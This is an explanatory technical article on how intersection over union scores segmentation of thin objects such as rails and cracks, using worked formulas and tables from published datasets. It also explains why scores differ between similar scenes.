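# Intersection over union on thin objects: why scores swing between similar scenes, and what a claim of robustness must show

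## What a segmentation model produces and how intersection over union scores it

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel in an image a class, such as sky, vegetation or rail. Intersection over union (IoU) is the usual score for how well the result matches a reference labelling of the same image. It runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for a perfect match. The score mostly matches what a viewer would expect on large objects, but on thin ones it can swing between similar scenes. For example, two frames filmed from a train cab a few seconds apart might show the same track and embankment in the same light. A model might score 0.8 on the rails in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, though a person comparing them would struggle to say what had changed.

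Developers use scores like these to support robustness claims. A robustness claim is a statement that performance stays acceptable across a named range of conditions, for example from clear weather to heavy rain. Whoever makes one must specify the range and what counts as acceptable, then show results from scenes across that range. A drop from 0.8 to 0.5 could be a failure that contradicts the claim, or it could come mostly from how the score is calculated. To tell which, a reader first needs to know what the model produces and what the score counts.

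### From probabilities to a mask

*RankSEG-RMA* (Wang and Dai, 2025) describes the procedure that most segmentation methods follow. A neural network estimates the probability of every class for each pixel, and the pixel then takes the class with the highest probability (the "argmax" rule). A pixel with 0.48 for rail, 0.40 for trackbed and 0.12 for vegetation is labelled rail, and so is a pixel with 0.99 for rail, because the label doesn't record the margin. With only two classes, rail and everything else, the rule amounts to a threshold at 0.5.

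The pixels that a model assigns to a class form its predicted mask for that class. Annotators draw the reference mask by hand, or generate it with software and then correct it. A scene (called a case in medical papers) is a test image together with its reference mask, and scoring it for one class means comparing the predicted mask with the reference mask.

### Counting the overlap

The comparison sorts pixels into four groups. True positives (TP) lie in both masks. False positives (FP) lie only in the predicted mask, false negatives (FN) only in the reference, and true negatives (TN) in neither. IoU divides the pixels in both masks by the pixels in either:

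IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Here is a patch of 30 pixels containing a rail two pixels wide. T marks a true positive, P a false positive, N a false negative and a dot a true negative.

```
. . T T . .
. . T T . .
. . T T . .
. . N T P .
. . N T P .
```

The reference rail runs straight down the third and fourth columns. The predicted rail follows it for three rows and then sits one pixel too far to the right. That makes 8 true positives, 2 false positives and 2 false negatives, so the IoU is 8/12, or 0.67, even though the model labelled 26 of the 30 pixels correctly. A sideways shift produces false negatives where the model misses the rail and false positives where it marks background as rail, and an object this narrow has few true positives to offset them.

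The formula doesn't include true negatives, so adding a thousand pixels of correctly labelled sky to the patch leaves the IoU at 0.67. When both masks are empty, the formula divides zero by zero, so evaluators need a rule for scenes without the object. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses two. With many classes, it leaves a class out of a scene's score whenever the reference lacks it, whatever the model predicted. With a single foreground class, it gives the scene a 0 if the model predicts the object anyway. The choice matters for rails because, under the first rule, predicting a rail in a scene without one doesn't lower the model's rail score.

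Medical papers more often report the Dice score, which counts the overlap twice: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). On the patch above it comes to 16/20, or 0.80. Taha and Hanbury (2015), in *Metrics for evaluating 3D medical image segmentation*, give the conversion in both directions:

Dice = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU) and IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice)

An IoU of 0.67 therefore always corresponds to a Dice score of 0.80. Dice is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. (Taha and Hanbury state the reverse, although their formulas are correct.) *Understanding the Impact of Evaluation Metrics in Kinetic Models for Consensus-Based Segmentation* gives the maximum gap as 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. The gap is widest at an IoU of about 0.41, so reporting Dice instead of IoU raises the score of a mediocre result the most.

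Taha and Hanbury's conclusion that IoU and Dice rank systems identically, and that reporting both adds no information, is right within one scene, where one score always rises with the other. Averages over several scenes can rank systems differently. Suppose one model has an IoU of 0.50 in each of two scenes and another has 0.20 and 0.82. The second model has a higher average IoU (0.51 to 0.50) but a lower average Dice (0.62 to 0.67), because converting IoU to Dice compresses differences at the top of the scale and stretches them at the bottom.

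The argmax rule does not always maximise Dice or IoU. Wang and Dai (2026) explain in *On the Relaxation of Conditional Independence Assumption for Image Segmentation* that the rule decides pixel by pixel, while both scores depend on the whole mask. Their 2025 paper gives an example with two pixels, whose foreground probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. The argmax rule marks only the first. If the two labels are independent, this gives an expected Dice score of 0.61, while marking both pixels gives 0.64. (The paper prints 0.827 instead of 0.64, apparently by mistake, but marking both still scores higher.) The argmax rule gives a slightly higher expected IoU here, 0.56 against 0.55, but marking both pixels becomes better once the second pixel's probability passes about 0.41.

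The effect is small in this toy example, but it is relevant to faint objects. Wang and Dai's 2026 method replaces only the final labelling step, without changing the trained network. They report its clearest gains in images with low contrast or small objects. A low score on a dim, distant rail may therefore be partly due to how the software turned probabilities into labels.

### Why pixel accuracy gave way to IoU

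The obvious alternative is pixel accuracy, the share of all pixels with the right label. It was among the first measures that segmentation researchers reported, but it works badly when a class is rare. If rails fill 1% of an image, a model that never predicts a rail is 99% accurate, though its IoU for rails is 0. A fairly good model might find four fifths of the rail pixels and wrongly label as many other pixels as rail as it misses. Its IoU for rails is 0.67, but because its errors cover 0.4% of the image, its accuracy is 99.6%, only 0.6 percentage points higher than that of the first model.

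Averaging accuracy class by class removes that problem but ignores false positives. PASCAL VOC, an annual object-recognition competition that ran until 2012, used this method in 2007. For each class, it measured the share of pixels truly belonging to that class that the model had labelled correctly. A model could label an entire photograph "car" and get a perfect score for cars. A model that drew every rail at three times its true width, covering the real rail each time, would also get 100% for rails, though its IoU would be one third.

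For 2008 the organisers switched to IoU, which puts false positives in the denominator. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, explains that the competition scored each class separately and ignored a strip of "void" pixels around the border of each object, which annotators had marked as neither object nor background. Ignoring the strip is reasonable for a cow or a bus, but an object a few pixels wide is nearly all border. VOC also added up the pixel counts of all test images before dividing. This method, now called pooled IoU, lets large objects outweigh small ones.

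Other datasets copied the measure. Five years after the switch, Csurka, Larlus and Perronnin (2013) called it the de facto standard, and it still is. For example, Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) use it in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* to score the segmentation of vegetation around railway tracks. Papers that give a single figure for a model usually give the mean IoU (mIoU), which is the average IoU over all classes.

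IoU fixed two specific faults of accuracy, but its popularity doesn't show that it suits every object. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) gathers known problems with image-analysis metrics from a large group of experts, mostly in biomedicine. Its warning signs for Dice and IoU include small structures, complex shapes, imperfect references and tasks where the centreline of an object matters. All of these can apply to a rail seen from a train cab.

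### What counts as a rail

Most published segmentation results for rails come from RailSem19, a public dataset of 8,500 images taken from the front of trains and trams. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *RailSem19*, drew the frames from 530 video sequences in 38 countries, in all four seasons and varied weather. They had to decide what to call a rail, and their answer differs from that of Cityscapes, the best-known dataset of street scenes. In Cityscapes the class "rail track" covers both rails and the ground between them. RailSem19 splits the same area up, with further labels for tram lines set into a road. For ordinary railways it uses three, shown here with the results of the first model that Zendel and colleagues trained on the data:

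| RailSem19 label | What the mask covers | Average share of the image | IoU on the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| rail-raised | the steel rails | 3.4% | 71.5% |
| rail-track | the space between a pair of rails | 5.9% | 81.9% |
| trackbed | the ground on the outer sides of the rails | 10.3% | 67.8% |

(The shares for all classes in the dataset add up to more than 100%, so they are probably averages over only those images that contain the class.)

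The physical widths differ much more than these shares do. The standard gauge, the distance between the inner faces of the two rails, is 1,435 mm. *RailSafeNet* (Valach and Gruber, 2025) uses this figure to estimate distances in tram footage. Bätz and colleagues put the distance between the outer edges at around 1.58 m, which leaves roughly 7 cm for the head of each rail, a twentieth of the gap between them. Only the steel rail is a thin object, a few pixels wide however long it runs. Where the whole track spans 200 pixels, each rail head is about 9 pixels wide and the gap about 180. Further up the image, where the track has narrowed to 40 pixels, each rail head is under 2 pixels wide and the gap is still 36.

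Confusing the two meanings would sharply lower a model's score. Suppose a model trained on the Cityscapes definition outlines the whole track area perfectly, and an evaluator compares its mask with a reference that marks only the steel rails. The rails make up about 145 mm of the 1,580 mm width that the model marked, so the IoU is 0.09.

In RailSem19, annotators marked each steel rail as a curve without width instead of tracing its outline. Software then thickened the curve into a band, with an assumed width at the bottom of the image that shrinks steadily to zero at the horizon. The shares in the table suggest that these bands are wider than the rails. At true head width, two rails would cover about a tenth as much of the image as the space between them, but in the dataset they cover more than half as much. Unpaired rails and the visible sides of the steel may account for part of the difference,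 but probably not all. If a reference band is twice as wide as the rail, a prediction that matches the steel exactly scores 0.5.

The IoU column shows that a wide object with an uncertain boundary can score worse than a thin one with a crisp boundary. The trackbed fills the most pixels of the three classes but scores lowest. Its outer edge is often vague, where gravel fades into grass, and software drew that edge too, at a calculated distance from the rails. The other two classes follow the expected pattern, with the thinner steel rails scoring ten points below the space between them.

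Scores from different papers on RailSem19 are also hard to compare. According to WildDash, the site that distributes the dataset, there is no official benchmark or public ranking, so researchers choose their own test images. Zendel and colleagues reported a mean IoU of 57.6% over all classes, on 500 images. Valach and Gruber report 65%, but for only 11 classes. They dropped the rest because the reference masks were poor, with many misleading annotations that they found by inspecting the data by hand. They also cleaned up the predicted masks and changed the IoU calculation to ignore small patches, with a size limit of 12 × 12 pixels. On all classes and without post-processing, their model reached 56.3%, slightly below the older baseline. The 65% and 57.6% therefore measure different things, though the model may still improve on the baseline for the 11 classes they kept.

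In the benchmark by Bätz and colleagues, annotators mark each rail as a line along the outer edge of its head, which avoids the question of width. This is a third meaning of "rail", after the steel and the track area. A line has no area, so IoU cannot score it until someone picks a thickness.

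## Why small errors cost thin objects so much

The thickness chosen for a rail largely determines how much a one-pixel offset lowers the IoU, while the rail's length has almost no effect. A short calculation shows both, and it also helps in judging whether a low score comes from the object's shape or from a bad prediction.

### A sideways shift

Suppose the reference mask is a straight strip w pixels wide and L pixels long. The predicted mask has the same shape but sits d pixels to one side, where d is less than w. The masks overlap in a strip w − d wide, and together they cover a strip w + d wide. Both strips are L long, so L cancels:

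IoU = (w − d)L / (w + d)L = (w − d) / (w + d)

Two rails of the same width get the same score for the same sideways shift, even if one is 50 pixels long and the other 5,000, because extra length adds correct and wrong pixels in the same proportion. Once the shift equals the width, the masks no longer overlap, and IoU stays at 0 however much further the prediction shifts.

In *Localization of Candidate Kikuchi Regions in RHEED Images*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the same formula for long strips. They needed it for Kikuchi bands, faint lines in the electron diffraction patterns of crystals. In *From Formulas to Protocols*, Pang and Zhao (2026) simulated thin lines and averaged the scores over 300 artificial masks. A one-pixel shift scored 0.500, which matches the formula for a line three pixels wide. Shifts of three and six pixels both scored 0, although the prediction still touches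 the line after a three-pixel shift and is well clear of it after six.

| Width of strip | IoU after a 1-pixel shift | IoU after a 2-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 pixels | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 pixels | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 9 pixels | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 20 pixels | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 180 pixels | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The 9-pixel and 180-pixel rows match the rail head and the space between the rails where a track is 200 pixels wide. A one-pixel shift there lowers the IoU of the rail head by 20 points and that of the space by only one.

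Solving the formula for d gives the largest shift that still reaches a score s, w(1 − s)/(1 + s). A score of 0.5 allows a shift of a third of the width, 0.8 allows a ninth, and 0.9 allows a nineteenth. For a four-pixel rail, a nineteenth is 0.21 pixels. A predicted mask is made of whole pixels, so it can't shift by that amount, but it can be one pixel off in some rows and exact in the others. The formula still works if d is the average displacement over all rows, as long as no row is off by more than the width. To score 0.90 on a four-pixel rail, the mask can be one pixel off in at most 21% of the rows.

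Real rails also appear narrower with distance. Suppose a reference band tapers from 9 pixels wide at the bottom of the image to nothing at the horizon, as the bands in RailSem19 do, and the prediction is the same band shifted sideways by one pixel. The bottom row scores 0.80. In the top ninth of the band, where the rail is less than a pixel wide, the two bands don't overlap. The band as a whole scores about 0.65.

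### Same area, different shape

It is tempting to put all this down to rails having few pixels, but a long rail can have plenty. A rail of 4 × 500 pixels covers 2,000 pixels, the same area as a square with sides of about 45 pixels. Shifting each by one pixel gives very different results:

| Object and direction of shift | Missed pixels | False pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, sideways | 500 | 500 | 0.60 |
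| Square, sideways | about 45 | about 45 | 0.96 |
| Rail, along its length | 4 | 4 | 0.996 |

When a mask shifts by one pixel, it misses a line of pixels along one edge of the object and covers a line of background along the opposite edge. Each line is as long as the object measured at right angles to the shift. That is 500 pixels when the rail's mask shifts sideways, 45 for the square's mask, and 4 when the rail's mask shifts along its length.

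For objects that are small in both dimensions, a small shift in any direction noticeably lowers the IoU. *ApneaEye* (2026), which describes a thermal-camera system for monitoring sleep apnoea, gives the example of a 9 × 6 pixel bounding box. A one-pixel shift gives an IoU of 0.80 horizontally, 0.71 vertically and 0.59 diagonally, and a two-pixel diagonal shift gives 0.35. For the long rail, a diagonal shift is hardly worse than a sideways one, because the lengthwise part of the movement barely changes the IoU.

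### Too fat or too thin

A model can also put an object in the right place but draw it too wide or too narrow. Let A be the area of the reference mask and P its perimeter, and suppose the prediction's boundary lies a small distance d outside the reference boundary all the way round. The prediction then contains the whole reference plus a border of roughly P × d false pixels:

IoU ≈ A / (A + Pd)

If the boundary lies the same distance inside instead, the prediction loses a border of about P × d pixels and adds nothing:

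IoU ≈ (A − Pd) / A = 1 − Pd/A

Both results depend on the ratio of perimeter to area. For the rail the ratio is 1,008/2,000, or about 0.50. For the square it is 179/2,000, or about 0.09. Exact pixel counts, including the corners, give these scores:

| Change to the mask | 4 × 500 rail | Square of equal area |
|---|---|---|
| Grown by 1 pixel all round | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Shrunk by 1 pixel all round | 0.50 | 0.91 |
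| Grown by 2 pixels all round | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Shrunk by 2 pixels all round | 0 | 0.83 |

*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same ratio of boundary to interior to explain why large objects usually have an advantage. As an object gets bigger, its boundary grows linearly and its interior quadratically, so boundary errors matter less. This holds for objects that grow in both directions, such as a square or a cow, but when a rail gets longer, its boundary and interior grow at the same rate. For a long strip of width w, the ratio settles at about 2/w, so only extra width lowers it.

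Reinke and colleagues recommend averaging scores separately for objects of similar size, so that small structures don't distort the results for large ones. If an evaluator measures size by pixel count, the rail and the square go in the same group, even though a one-pixel shift lowers the rail's score nine times as much as the square's. Thin objects should be grouped by width instead.

The table also shows that shrinking a mask lowers IoU more than growing it by the same distance. False pixels only enlarge the denominator, while missing pixels reduce the numerator and leave the denominator at A. If x = Pd/A, the score is 1/(1 + x) after growing and 1 − x after shrinking, a difference of x²/(1 + x). This difference is 0.17 for the rail and under 0.01 for the square, so the imbalance is large on thin objects and hard to notice on compact ones.

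When a line's position is uncertain, a model can therefore score higher on average by drawing the line too thick. Suppose a two-pixel-wide line is equally likely to be in any of five positions: centered, or shifted one or two pixels to either side. A centered two-pixel guess has an expected IoU of 0.33, while a centered four-pixel band has 0.38, even though its width is always wrong. If the line can be at most one pixel off center, the thicker band loses its advantage, with an expected IoU of 0.50 against 0.56 for the two-pixel guess.

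Thickness alone can spread scores widely. Benz and Rodehorst (2022), in *Image-based Detection of Structural Defects using Hierarchical Multi-Scale Attention*, show one wall crack segmented by three networks, with IoUs of 0.73, 0.55 and 0.30. When they reduced every mask to its centreline and allowed a tolerance of 4 pixels, all three scored about 0.98 or higher. The predictions matched in where the crack ran and differed mostly in thickness. When a prediction covers the whole crack, IoU is the true width divided by the predicted width, so a line a little over three times the true width would score about 0.30.

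### What the catalogues of pitfalls add

Specialists already know about these effects. A drawing in the 2021 picture catalogue shows that a single-pixel difference between two predictions changes the score of a large structure little but that of a small one substantially. Another drawing shows that a prediction with one layer of pixels too many scores better than a prediction with one layer too few. The taxonomy that Reinke and colleagues published later covers both effects. They developed it through a Delphi process, in which experts answer successive rounds of surveys until they reach a consensus. The 62 participants identified 37 sources of pitfalls, and a literature search found only 68% of those sources. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of metrics for checking the quality of medical data, repeats the warning about single pixels in its entry on IoU and advises adding a boundary-based measure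 wherever boundaries matter.

The drawings in these catalogues prove that the effects exist, because anyone can recount the pixels, but they don't show how often the effects change the outcome of a real comparison. Some evidence suggests that people choose metrics without much thought. Reinke and colleagues asked the organisers of 138 biomedical image-analysis competitions, held between 2018 and 2022, why they chose their metrics. In 24% of the competitions, the reason was common practice in the field.

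### An early example from a vineyard

A real comparison of two widths comes from viticulture. Zabawa, Kicherer and colleagues (2020), in *Counting of Grapevine Berries in Images via Semantic Segmentation*, wanted to count grapes in photographs taken from a converted harvester. Touching berries would merge into a single blob, so they gave the outer rim of every berry its own class, "edge", with a fixed width. They tried widths of three pixels and two:

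| Class | IoU with 3-pixel edges | IoU with 2-pixel edges |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Berry | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| Edge | 53.7% | 42.0% |

The edge class lost nearly 12 points, while the other two improved slightly. The strip formula accounts for most of the drop. A score of 53.7% on a three-pixel edge implies an average sideways displacement of 0.90 pixels, and 42.0% on a two-pixel edge implies 0.82. The network was probably about as accurate in both cases, but the same error lowers the score more on a narrower edge.

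The error may be extra thickness rather than displacement, since Zabawa and colleagues report that the predicted edges were thicker than the reference. If the whole error is treated as extra thickness, the two cases are still similar, with about 2.6 surplus pixels in one and 2.8 in the other. The thick edges may result from the incentive described above, because the training procedure directly rewarded a high IoU.

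Only four images were available for testing, so the exact scores are not very reliable. Cross-validation on 30 images, with two-pixel edges only, gave 39.2% for the edge class, so at least the low score wasn't a fluke of those four images.

The system found berries more reliably with two-pixel edges than with thick ones in both of the vine-training systems studied. Its F1 score, which is the Dice formula applied to whole berries instead of pixels, was 89.5% with two-pixel edges against 86.5% with thick edges in one, and 84.6% against 81.8% in the other. Thick edges left some of the smallest berries with no interior, so the system couldn't count them. Yet the thick-edge version had the higher edge IoU and the higher average over the three classes (76% against 73%), so anyone choosing by either score would have picked the version that was worse at counting berries.

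### One score, several errors

An IoU of 0.60 on the 4 × 500 rail may mean that the whole prediction is one pixel off. It may also mean that 40% of the rail is missing. The table adds two more errors with the same score:

| Error | True positives | False positives | False negatives | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rail one pixel to the side | 1,500 | 500 | 500 | 0.60 |
| 200 pixels of length missing | 1,200 | 0 | 800 | 0.60 |
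| Complete rail, plus a false rail 333 pixels long in the grass | 2,000 | 1,332 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 125 pixels of length missing, plus a false rail 125 pixels long | 1,500 | 500 | 500 | 0.60 |

Shifting a rail mask by one pixel matters much less than missing 40% of the rail. A rail head is roughly 7 cm wide, so where it spans four pixels, a one-pixel shift is less than 2 cm on the ground, which would affect few uses of the mask. The missing 40% could hide which way the track goes at a junction.

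Reporting false positives and false negatives separately helps with some of these cases. The missing stretch has no false positives, and the complete rail with a false one beside it has no false negatives. But the harmless shift has the same counts as the last row of the table, where part of the rail is gone and a false one has appeared elsewhere. No formula built only from these counts, including Dice and pixel accuracy, can separate those two cases. In a controlled version of this comparison, Pang and Zhao moved areas of correct and false pixels into four layouts without changing the counts, and IoU was 0.275 every time. Separating such cases requires a measure that uses the position of the errors, such as the distance between the predicted and true boundaries.

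An error that matters can also barely lower IoU. A gap one pixel long splits the predicted rail in two but removes only four pixels, so the IoU is still 0.998. The one-pixel shift lowers IoU 200 times as much, even though it leaves the rail in one piece.

Missing length does have one useful property. It costs a thin object and a wide one the same, since losing a fifth of the length gives 0.80 at any width. That allows a rough check on the RailSem19 scores, where the first published model reached 71.5% on the steel rails and 81.9% on the space between them. Going by their shares of the image, the space is about three and a half times as wide as the band for one rail. If the model's only fault were a sideways displacement, equal for both classes, then 81.9% on the space would imply about 49% on the rails. The actual figure is far higher. Part of the loss therefore probably comes from errors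 that affect both classes alike, such as tracks that the model missed or invented. (The shares are averages over many images, so this is an indication and no more.)

### Testing an explanation: cracks in concrete

Thin shapes lower scores, so they are a convenient explanation for any low score. A recent example shows how to check that explanation. In *SAM3-LoRA*, Malaisree, Youwai and colleagues (2026) adapted SAM3, a general segmentation model that takes a text prompt such as "crack", to photographs of damaged concrete. They left the original model's weights unchanged and trained a small number of added ones, in a "Light" and a "Full" version. They tested on their own tunnel photographs and on S2DS, the public dataset created by Benz and Rodehorst.

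Before adaptation, SAM3 marked 99.11% of the true crack pixels in S2DS (a recall of 0.9911), but its IoU was only 0.1533. Malaisree and colleagues say this is expected for a thin target. They argue that if a model misplaces the outline of such a narrow structure by one or two pixels, this has a large effect on the union but hardly any on the intersection.

The two published figures are enough to work out how many false pixels there were. Per true crack pixel, the intersection is the recall R, and the union is 1 plus the number of false pixels f. So IoU = R/(1 + f), and f = R/IoU − 1. For the unadapted model that gives 0.9911/0.1533 − 1, or about 5.5 false pixels for every true one. The same sum for all their crack results gives:

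| Test set and model | Recall | IoU | False pixels per true crack pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2DS, before adaptation | 0.991 | 0.153 | 5.5 |
| S2DS, Light | 0.897 | 0.424 | 1.1 |
| S2DS, Full | 0.879 | 0.432 | 1.0 |
| Tunnel, before adaptation | 0.720 | 0.199 | 2.6 |
| Tunnel, Light | 0.794 | 0.226 | 2.5 |
| Tunnel, Full | 0.782 | 0.337 | 1.3 |

If the 5.5 false pixels lie in even bands along both sides of the crack, each band is about 2.7 times as wide as the crack itself. A one-pixel band would then imply a crack 0.37 pixels wide, and a two-pixel band a crack 0.73 pixels wide. If the crack is "a few pixels wide", bands this narrow are far from enough to explain an IoU of 0.15. For a crack three pixels wide, one extra pixel on each side gives an IoU of 0.60, and two give 0.43.

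Image resolution complicates this explanation. S2DS images measure 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, but Malaisree and colleagues computed IoU on a 288 × 288 grid. Benz and Rodehorst count about 0.6 million crack pixels in the 180 training images that contain cracks. If a typical crack crosses the image once, its average width is a little over 3 pixels in the photograph and about 0.9 on the coarse grid. Each false band would then be about 2.5 pixels wide on the coarse grid, not far from the one or two pixels in the explanation. But each grid pixel is as wide as more than three and a half pixels of the photograph. At full size, the model would have drawn a stripe about 21 pixels wide over a crack about 3 pixels wide, which most people would call a poor outline.

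The width is a rough estimate. Cracks that branch or curve are longer than the image is wide, so they must be thinner to cover the same number of pixels. If they were half as wide as estimated, a band of about 1.3 coarse pixels would be enough, and the explanation would hold on the grid used for scoring.

The false pixels are unlikely to have come from just a few very bad images, because the average score over separate images is also low. In some tunnel photographs, the unadapted model marked nearly the whole frame as damage. The crack score for S2DS appears to be a pooled IoU, and by the same rough estimate, a single image with half its frame wrongly marked could supply all the false pixels in the test set. But Malaisree and colleagues also report a mean IoU of 0.0931 per combination of image and prompt. Of the 47 combinations, 20 were for spalling (concrete that has broken away), and the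 unadapted model found no spalling pixels, so those should all have scored 0. That leaves an average of about 0.16 for the 27 crack images. If one of them had scored very badly and the other 26 well, the average would be much higher.

So the unadapted model probably drew most cracks far too broadly. Elsewhere in the paper, Malaisree and colleagues describe predictions that cover the crack "along with a large surrounding area". The thinness of the cracks made the score worse, but a stripe several times too wide is still inaccurate. Their explanation suits the adapted models better. If the predicted boundary of a two-pixel-wide crack is one pixel too far out on each side, and there are hardly any false detections elsewhere, the result is one false pixel per true pixel. On S2DS, adaptation removed about four fifths of the false pixels but made the model miss about a tenth of the crack. On the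 tunnel photographs, the Light version barely reduced the false pixels at all.

Malaisree and colleagues make a related argument about average precision, a summary of detection quality. Object detection usually counts a prediction as a hit only if it matches a whole object with an IoU above some threshold, often 0.5. A crack predicted in two equal pieces then counts as one miss and two false alarms, even if the pieces together cover it perfectly. They use this to explain why the adapted model has a pixel IoU of 0.86 on S2DS but an average precision of only 0.22. The penalty is real, but this comparison overstates it because the 0.86 combines cracks with spalling, and the test images contain about 4.2 million spalling pixels and only 0.1 million crack pixels. On cracks alone, the pixel IoU is 0.43 at best, so many of the failed matches may come from poor outlines rather than broken ones.

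High scores on these cracks seem possible. Benz and Rodehorst's network reached an IoU of 0.91 for cracks on the S2DS test images. By the strip formula, that means an average displacement of about a seventh of a pixel on a crack 3 pixels wide. Two people drawing the same crack would normally differ by more than that, so the score calls for some caution. It also covers the whole test set, and on the single crack that Benz and Rodehorst use to compare three networks, the same network scored 0.30.

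## Why two scenes that look alike can score far apart

Benz and Rodehorst's network scored 0.91 over a whole test set but 0.30 on a single crack. The network may have failed on that crack, but the low score may also come from the scene, the reference mask or the scoring rule. Six causes can produce such a gap, and several can contribute to the same low score.

### The number of rail pixels

Suppose a model finds every rail pixel in two scenes but also labels 500 pixels of cable duct as rail in each. The first scene shows a station, and the second, filmed shortly after the train has left, shows a single track.

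| Scene | Rail pixels | False pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 10,000 | 500 | 0.95 |
| Single track | 1,000 | 500 | 0.67 |

Adding 500 false pixels lowers the score by 5 points in the station scene, which has 10,000 rail pixels, and by 33 points in the single-track scene, which has 1,000. To score 0.95 on the single track, the model could add at most 52 false pixels. Missing 500 rail pixels lowers the score even more than adding 500 false ones, leaving the station at 0.95 and the single track at 0.50.

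This effect only occurs with errors that don't grow with the amount of rail. A sideways shift lowers the score by the same amount at any rail length, as the strip formula shows. An evaluator can check for this by listing the number of reference pixels next to each score. If the low scores are mostly in scenes with few rail pixels, and the count of wrong pixels stays about the same, the model isn't doing worse in those scenes.

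### Probabilities near the threshold

Suppose a model separates rail from background in a scene with 1,000 pixels of nearby rail and 1,000 of distant rail. It gives the nearby pixels a rail probability of 0.99 and the distant ones 0.52. Both values are above 0.5, so the IoU is 1. In the next frame, a little haze lowers the distant pixels to 0.48. The distant track disappears from the mask and the IoU drops to 0.50.

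The model's output has hardly changed. If the score used probabilities instead of labels, counting each distant pixel as 0.52 or 0.48 of a hit and treating the nearby ones as certain, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.74. With more than two classes there is no fixed threshold, but the same thing happens when another class becomes more probable than rail, for example when trackbed rises to 0.49 and rail falls to 0.48. The pixels of a distant track look much alike, so they will often change label together.

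Rescoring the frame with a threshold of 0.45 would restore the track and show that the model had detected it, if only weakly. The loss could still be harmful if the software on the train receives only the labels, because the track is missing from them.

### Errors and rules in the reference

A perfect prediction can still score badly if the reference is slightly wrong. Suppose a rail is four pixels wide, and annotators draw it correctly in a third of scenes, one pixel too far left in another third, and one pixel too far right in the rest. A prediction that matches the real rail scores 1.00 where the annotation is correct and 0.60 elsewhere, for an average of 0.73. No model can have a higher expected score unless it learns to predict the annotators' errors.

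Two annotators with these habits would agree with each other even less, with an average IoU of 0.67, because they sometimes err in opposite directions. Agreement between annotators is therefore a useful guide to the highest attainable score, but a model can exceed it without having copied either annotator.

Label width is another source of error. Miltiadous (2025), in *Leveraging Autonomous Train Operation Cameras for Rail Track Monitoring*, needed rail masks to look for surface defects in OSDaR23, a German dataset filmed from a track maintenance vehicle. The dataset marks rails as lines along their outer edges. After measuring rails by hand in 21 images, Miltiadous thickened the lines to between 1 pixel at the top of the image and 35 at the bottom. Miltiadous used these masks to cut out image patches, but any IoU computed against them would depend on the chosen widths.

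Software also has to thicken lines along an edge towards the correct side. If it centred a band of the right width on the outer edge, half the band would lie on the ballast, and a perfect prediction would score one third. If it thickened the line away from the rail, a perfect prediction would score 0. Miltiadous found six entries that didn't follow the outer edge and nine frames whose labels named the wrong side of the track.

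Even precise annotations can differ because annotators follow different rules. Bätz and colleagues continue a rail behind an obstacle if its position is clear, and otherwise exclude the area from scoring. Suppose people hide a fifth of a rail whose position is clear, and another dataset labels only the visible part. A model that draws the rail through the people scores 1.00 under the first rule and 0.80 under the second. A model that marks only the visible part scores 0.80 under the first and 1.00 under the second. Plants cause a similar problem, because Bätz and colleagues point out that RailSem19 tends to label vegetation growing on the track with the track classes.

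*Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) gives an idea of how much label errors matter for broader objects. It adds controlled errors to the labels of satellite and aerial images and records how far the mean IoU on test images falls. For burnt land, the mildest boundary errors lowered it by about 2 to 4 points and the next level by about 12 to 15. Within 3 pixels of a boundary, the most damaging errors were boundary errors for burnt land but overly coarse labels for the aerial images, so an estimate from one dataset may not hold for another.

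### Absent and nearly absent classes

Suppose 90 of 100 test scenes contain rails, with an average IoU of 0.70. Of the other ten, the model correctly marks nothing in six and invents a rail in four. The average then depends on the rule for scenes without rails:

| Rule for the ten scenes without rails | Scenes counted | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 90 | 0.70 |
| Score invented rails as 0, leave out correct empty masks | 94 | 0.67 |
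| Score invented rails as 0 and correct empty masks as 1 | 100 | 0.69 |
| Score all ten as 0 | 100 | 0.63 |

Wang and colleagues use the first rule with many classes. The last rule penalises correct results, but programmers can introduce it by accident. They often add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which turns 0/0 into 0. If they also add it to the numerator, the result is 1.

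A class that is nearly absent can make two almost identical frames score far apart. Suppose a neighbouring track is leaving the picture, with 12 rail pixels left in one frame and none in the next. If a model marks no rail pixels in either frame, the rail class scores 0 in the first, while in the second it scores 1 or is left out of the average. If ten other classes each score 0.80 in the first frame, missing those 12 pixels lowers the frame's mIoU, the mean over classes, from 0.80 to 0.73.

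### Resizing and coarse output

Many networks predict on a coarser grid than the image. SegFormer, which Valach and Gruber used to find tram rails, has a grid a quarter as wide and a quarter as high as its input. If each grid cell is four pixels wide, the best possible score for a vertical four-pixel rail depends on where the rail happens to fall:

| Position of the rail | Rail pixels per row in each cell | Best possible IoU |
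|---|---|---|
| Aligned with a cell | 4 | 1.00 |
| One pixel to the right | 3 and 1 | 0.60 |
| Two pixels to the right | 2 and 2 | 0.50 |
| Three pixels to the right | 1 and 3 | 0.60 |

A camera movement of two pixels can halve the best possible score. A gently slanting rail passes through all four positions and can score up to about 0.64. In practice, software usually interpolates between cells before it assigns labels, which recovers some of the loss.

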